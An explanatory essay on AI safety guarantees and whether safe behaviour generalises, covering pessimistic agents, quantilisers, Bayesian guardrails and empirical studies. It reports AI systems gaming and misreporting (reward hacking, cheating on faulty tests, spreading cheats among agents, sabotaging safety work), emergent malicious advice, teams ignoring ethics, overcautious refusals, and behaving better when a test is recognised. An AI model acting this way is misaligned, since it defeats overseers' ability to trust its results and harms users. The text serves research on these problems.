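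An agent that tries the policy on its first step, however far the situation is from the familiar one, can have an infinite expected loss if very distant situations are common enough. If all situations are very far away, no algorithm can guarantee good results, because testing the policy there risks a huge loss. But when the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, a cautious agent can bring its average regret down to zero. It experiments only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops following the policy wherever the evidence shows it is harmful.

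This region grows with the planned length of the run, because a longer run can absorb a larger loss. That makes sense when the loss is money, but it is much less acceptable when the loss is a patient's life, which better results on later patients cannot make up for. The guarantee also holds only if abstaining is harmless, so it would not cover the ventilator.

### Expecting the worst of plausible worlds

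*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces distances with a list of world-models that each predict the agent's observations and rewards. The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it on the evidence to get a posterior. The list can include a model of every computable environment, as in Solomonoff's method.

An agent that is 95% pessimistic takes the most probable world-models until their combined posterior probability exceeds 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If that worst case is zero for every policy, the agent defers to a mentor. Otherwise, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the mentor's expected reward in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst case by more than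 a random margin.

Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It can also do better. For example, if a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time.

The safety theorem shows that, for any event within a chosen limit on computational complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The event might be draining a reactor while it is hot. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

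The proof uses a second model that is identical to the true world until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Because the two make the same predictions before the event, no observation up to that point can change the ratio c between their probabilities. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the second model among those it considers, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or calls the mentor.

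With pessimism β and a prior probability w for the true world-model, the theorem holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

For w = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999999, so the agent must consider all but the least probable billionth of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first. This would raise the probability of the true model but not c, because no evidence before the event can distinguish the twins. An event that takes longer to describe usually has a smaller c, and so requires more pessimism.

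This comes closer than most proposals to a criterion for every task, because it doesn't need a definition of harm. But the agent has the same reason to avoid the first successful cure for a disease as the first poisoning. The theorem also doesn't protect against repeating a disaster that has already happened. In an emergency where every available action is new, the agent has to rely on the mentor, who may be absent or just as surprised. The calculation is also intractable except for very simple lists of models.

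### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilisers, which Everitt and colleagues used against corrupt rewards, limit how far a system can depart from behaviour that people already trust. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the need for them with an agent told to win money on the stock market. The agent might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

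A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people choose them. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds for any measure of harm that cannot be negative, including harms that nobody has thought of.

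Suppose one human trade in a million would crash the market. A maximiser picks the trade with the highest expected profit, which may be one that causes a crash. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 1% of trades, so even if every crash-causing trade is in that group, the chance of picking one is at most one in 10,000. A developer can get the same bound by drawing 100 trades from the base distribution and executing the one with the highest expected profit, because the chance that any of the 100 is harmful is at most 100 times the chance that a single draw is.

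Among methods that guarantee this factor for every possible cost, quantilising also gives the highest expected profit. The guarantee means that no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, and expected profit is highest when the top-ranked actions get this full increase. A KL penalty sets no such limit. In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues' work, a very small divergence raised the probability of an extreme output from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could raise it to 10⁻¹⁶ at most.

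The guarantee weakens over many steps. If the base distribution's risk is at most one in a million at every step, whatever has happened before, the quantiliser's risk is at most one in 10,000 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of disaster could reach 63%.

The problem is worse when harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose a crash requires ten particular trades in a row, and people make each one 1% of the time. They would complete the sequence by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts. If those trades rank highest at each step, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes all ten with certainty.

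Choosing among whole plans instead of single steps restores the factor of 100 but reduces the expected gain. If daily profits are independent and normally distributed, choosing from the top 1% of trades each day for 100 days raises expected total profit by about 267 standard deviations of one day's profit. Choosing from the top 1% of 100-day plans raises it by only about 27 of those standard deviations.

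The bound also depends on the base distribution. If 5% of its actions are harmful, the bound for q = 0.01 is 500%, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 100%. By the earlier calculation, showing that harm is as rare as one in a million would take about three million harmless trials, all under the conditions of use. For a task nobody has done before, there may be no trusted behaviour to use as the base.

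### Theories that can veto an action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates can miss a danger that only a minority sees. The highest estimate is never lower than the correct member's, but it may come from a very improbable theory. The guardrail therefore looks for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

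Suppose three theories remain after the guardrail has updated on its data:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average estimate is about 0.8%. If the data come independently from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can multiply the two numbers in each row and use the theory with the largest product. Here that is C, so the guardrail's estimate of the chance of harm is 60%. With enough data, this estimate is never below the true chance, because the true theory's posterior approaches 1. However, the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

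An acting agent's data are not independent, since each action affects what it sees next. For this case, the guardrail is designed so that a single theory can be enough to block an action, provided its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α = 0.05, A and B qualify and the estimate is 2%. With α = 0.005, C qualifies too and the estimate rises to 60%.

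The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Suppose that prior is 1% and δ is 5%. The inverse of the true theory's probability starts at 100 and on average cannot rise as data come in, so the chance that it ever reaches 2,000 is at most 100/2,000, or 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory always keeps more than 0.05% of the posterior, and any α below 0.0005 guarantees it a veto.

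If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million, and a great many false theories can then block actions too. If its prior is zero, the guarantee disappears. The prior is the inductive bias that every learner needs. A broad prior is more likely to include the truth but makes the guardrail block more actions.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a certain level, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. For intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories.

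A guardrail that used the true chance of harm also failed often when its limit was 10% per action. If each action carries exactly that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%. The criterion "hand the decision to a person whenever the estimated chance of harm exceeds one in a thousand" has the same weakness. Even with perfect estimates, a system that took 1,000 actions just under the limit could have about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

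The paper also considers tampering with the equipment that records harm. As long as the equipment works, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so the guardrail can keep using both to block actions. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail could block an agent's first attempt. Open problems include computing the probabilities, limiting overcaution, and stopping an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

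*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a larger design along these lines, called Scientist AI, which explains the world and answers questions instead of pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories from data, another uses them to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail for other AI agents.

A system that only predicts does not have to explore dangerous actions, but it can't learn from observation alone what happens when somebody presses a button that nobody has pressed before. If it is used as a guardrail, it also needs a harmless alternative to whatever it blocks. People may act on its answers, so a wrong answer can still lead to irreversible harm.

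### When no single decision matters much

Much of this machinery is unnecessary if mistakes are small. Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can't do much damage, so that only the combined effect of many decisions matters. Good average performance is then enough, because developers can train the system on the decisions it actually faces and, if conditions change, retrain it on new examples before the losses add up.

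For instance, suppose a bad film recommendation does one unit of harm, people would tolerate 10,000 units, and developers notice and fix a fault within 100 bad recommendations. The fault then does at most 1% of the tolerable harm. Nobody had to foresee the fault or detect the unfamiliar situation that caused it. The no-free-lunch theorems and distribution shift still lead to errors, but the harm from them is tolerable.

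The condition applies to the setting as well as the system, and requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because retraining could not undo either. A task with low stakes for each user may also not have low stakes overall. At a million uses a day, a fault that takes a week to fix affects seven million decisions. People can also misjudge the stakes, as the designers of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did.

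## Whether safe behaviour carries over between tasks in current models

The theorems allow a broad guarantee if AI systems have an inductive bias that suits the tasks people set. For a language model, that bias might resemble a stable character, so that a model that learned to behave well on some tasks would also behave well on very different ones. Researchers have tested this by training models on one kind of task and measuring their behaviour on others, and by checking how much their behaviour varies when the task barely changes.

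### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that one trait can govern many tasks is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short round of further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user such code without warning.

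Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models broadly misaligned, although a reward carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. This would fit the bias towards simplicity, since "act like a villain" may be a simpler change than "give bad advice, but only about cars".

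Developers often reward cheating by accident when they train models. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. They first trained models on factual descriptions of such tricks, then used reinforcement learning in environments where the tricks worked. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report that those models began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work, around the time in training that they learned to cheat.

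MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this spread with a method related to "inoculation prompting", in which developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to do so later without the instruction. As with the educational framing, the bad act is then weaker evidence about the character of whoever performs it. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

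### Shared features and shared parameters

To find out what the narrow and broad behaviour have in common, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They picked the ten of its 2.1 million features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

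Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it reads, including villains. Training on wrong answers strengthens any character who would give such answers, and that character also behaves badly elsewhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. Amplifying single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in previously well-behaved models. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

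In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied parameters instead of features. They set to zero the parameters that contributed most to harmful answers but little to ordinary tasks. These made up at most about 0.001% of the total, or some 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. This sharply reduced the model's ability to produce harmful material, and the effect carried over between types of harm. For example, zeroing the parameters behind malicious software also reduced hate speech. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it.

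This is strong evidence of a shared mechanism, but removing that mechanism is not a dependable safeguard. The altered models refused harmless questions about money more often, and fine-tuning them on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability.

There also seems to be more than one mechanism. Orgad and colleagues found a second small set of parameters behind emergent misalignment, and this set also had much in common across fine-tuning topics. Removing the first set did not reduce emergent misalignment. A criterion that tested only for the ability to produce harmful material could therefore pass a model prone to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

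### How quickly good training repairs a model

If one trait causes many failures, a small correction might fix them all. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to almost zero. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from code. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels by the end of training.

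Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with such results. They alternately fine-tuned a medium-sized open model on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, which then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round misaligned the model again.

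The study covers one model and mainly one topic, so it doesn't refute the earlier results on repairs. But it shows that a superficial property of the training text can look like a change of character. The misaligned model also showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions. This agrees with the evidence from parameters that the two problems are separate.

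### Training for good character

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They generated realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and business, that called for traits like truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They used these conversations for 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, rewarding it for showing the traits. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing power on standard data only. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in its training and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

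In a stricter experiment, all the special conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%, which is a large gain but still a bad result.

Two checks make the result more convincing. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the original mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement, so the improvement came from rewarding good behaviour. The model trained on all twelve fields also refused more often, including in everyday conversations, where refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they compared only answers where neither model refused, so extra caution doesn't explain all of the improvement.

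Good character may also persist through later harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, this model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of a model without the training fell by 0.36. The second model had no reinforcement learning at all, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general.

This resistance has limits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that when later rewards favoured bad behaviour, character training could slow a model's learning of it but not prevent it, and that the reasons given for the rules made little difference. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, however, an Anthropic study from the same year, *Teaching Claude Why*, found that documents explaining why a behaviour is desirable improved conduct in new situations more than examples of the behaviour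 alone.

Good behaviour therefore generalises, and developers have good reason to train for it. But these experiments measure improvements in average scores, while a uniform guarantee would require an acceptable result on every task, including the three tests where the model got worse.

### Errors without a consistent cause

A bad trait would tend to make a model fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error fits that description. They ran each question at least 30 times and used the decomposition

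error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg. One model always recommends 13 mg, while another recommends 7 mg or 13 mg with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 9, but it comes entirely from bias in the first model and entirely from variance in the second. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

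Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Long reasoning could be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Within one family of models, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy.

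Larger models still made fewer errors overall, because incoherence is only a share of the total. Averaging nine independent recommendations from the second model would also reduce the variance from 9 to 1, but this doesn't help if a nurse has already given the patient the first dose. Good character may therefore not be enough for long tasks with irreversible steps, because some failures don't come from a consistent aim that training could correct.

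These tests had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to matter more when developers reward the wrong thing, as in the reward-hacking studies.

### Easy questions and close variants

Newer models are inconsistent even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model had six tries at every question. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average chance of answering all four variants in a family correctly four times each was 85.8%. The best model on this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

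If each try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because a model that gets a question wrong once often gets it wrong on every try. A model that fails one variant is much less likely to fail the others. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

Different models often struggled with the same question. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the models made very few errors on the other three. This is further reason to doubt that different models fail independently.

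Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had already got wrong, so the 3% figure is not an estimate of everyday error. The test measures accuracy, so its relevance to safety is indirect. Since 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, a safeguard that depends on noticing a person in a picture could work in one scene and fail in a nearly identical one, even if the model's goals are safe.

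### The same model in a team

A model's behaviour on the same task can also change when other agents are present. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. An agent could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or break its instructions by cheating to pass the test.

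Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected reduced further cheating but did not prevent it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

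The effect partly carried over to new work. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The models' parameters never changed, so most of the carry-over must have come from the conversation.

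There were also large exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Honest agents could also limit cheating by warning others. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 2 of 80 cheated after two warnings. All the tasks involved programming, so other kinds of rule-breaking may spread more or less easily.

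Teams can behave worse than their members even when nobody plants a cheat. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with an organisation of agents based on the same model, using the same twelve jobs. Ten were consulting projects inspired by US enforcement cases, such as raising a regional bank's profits. The other two were software projects, including a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. On average, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics.

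For Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the team's on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the division of labour, because agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem overlooked the ethical limits on the whole. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Shen and colleagues designed the jobs so that profit conflicted with ethics, and they do not claim that every model shows the gap. Their results still refute the assumption that a team is safe whenever each member is safe alone.

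### From tested tasks to untested ones

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, that do well on one safety test also do well on others, which would suggest a general safety trait. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. This is more than chance would produce, but it means that one ranking accounts for only about 1% of the variation in another. Some correlations were much higher, such as the 0.85 between a combined score for the traits and a test of factual accuracy.

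Even a perfect correlation between tests would not show that a model is safe. Suppose five models fail 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of the time on one test, and each fails 20 percentage points more often on another. The correlation is 1, but the best model still fails the second test 21% of the time. A correlation describes differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share. It also helps predict behaviour on an untested task only if that task depends on the same trait. In the CoinRun example, reaching the coin and going right were perfectly correlated until the researchers moved the coin.

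The training experiments are better evidence than correlations because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect elsewhere. These experiments justify expecting some improvement on new tasks that resemble the tested ones. However, a model may behave better because it recognises a test. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this concern with 16 tests based on real use of their products. Their model improved on 14, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points instead of 9.1.

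To bound a failure rate, testers can generalise the earlier test of 3,000 error-free trials. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the failure probability p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n. That is 0.1% for 3,000 trials, as in the earlier test, and 1% for 300 trials.

This bound holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose a tester asks 500 questions six times each and sees no failures. If the model always gets the same result on a given question, the 3,000 trials count as only 500, and the bound is 0.6% instead of 0.1%. If the questions also came in families of four, and the model always passed or failed all four, there would be only 125 independent trials and the bound would be 2.4%. Kelly and colleagues found that results were strongly related across repeats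 of a question but only weakly across variants, so a tester with a limited budget would usually learn more from new variants than from repeats.

The same rule applies to whole tasks. Suppose a tester picks 300 tasks at random from a list of a million and correctly establishes that a system is safe on all of them. The system could still be unsafe on about 1% of the list, or 10,000 tasks. If only one task on the list were unsafe, the tester would have to check 950,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

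Researchers choose safety tests they can build and grade, so the tests are not a random sample of tasks. The 3/n rule and similar rules also give bounds only for the conditions tested. Thousands of trials with Vaid's agents working alone could measure their 7% cheating rate very precisely, but would give no bound on how often the same agents cheat in a team.
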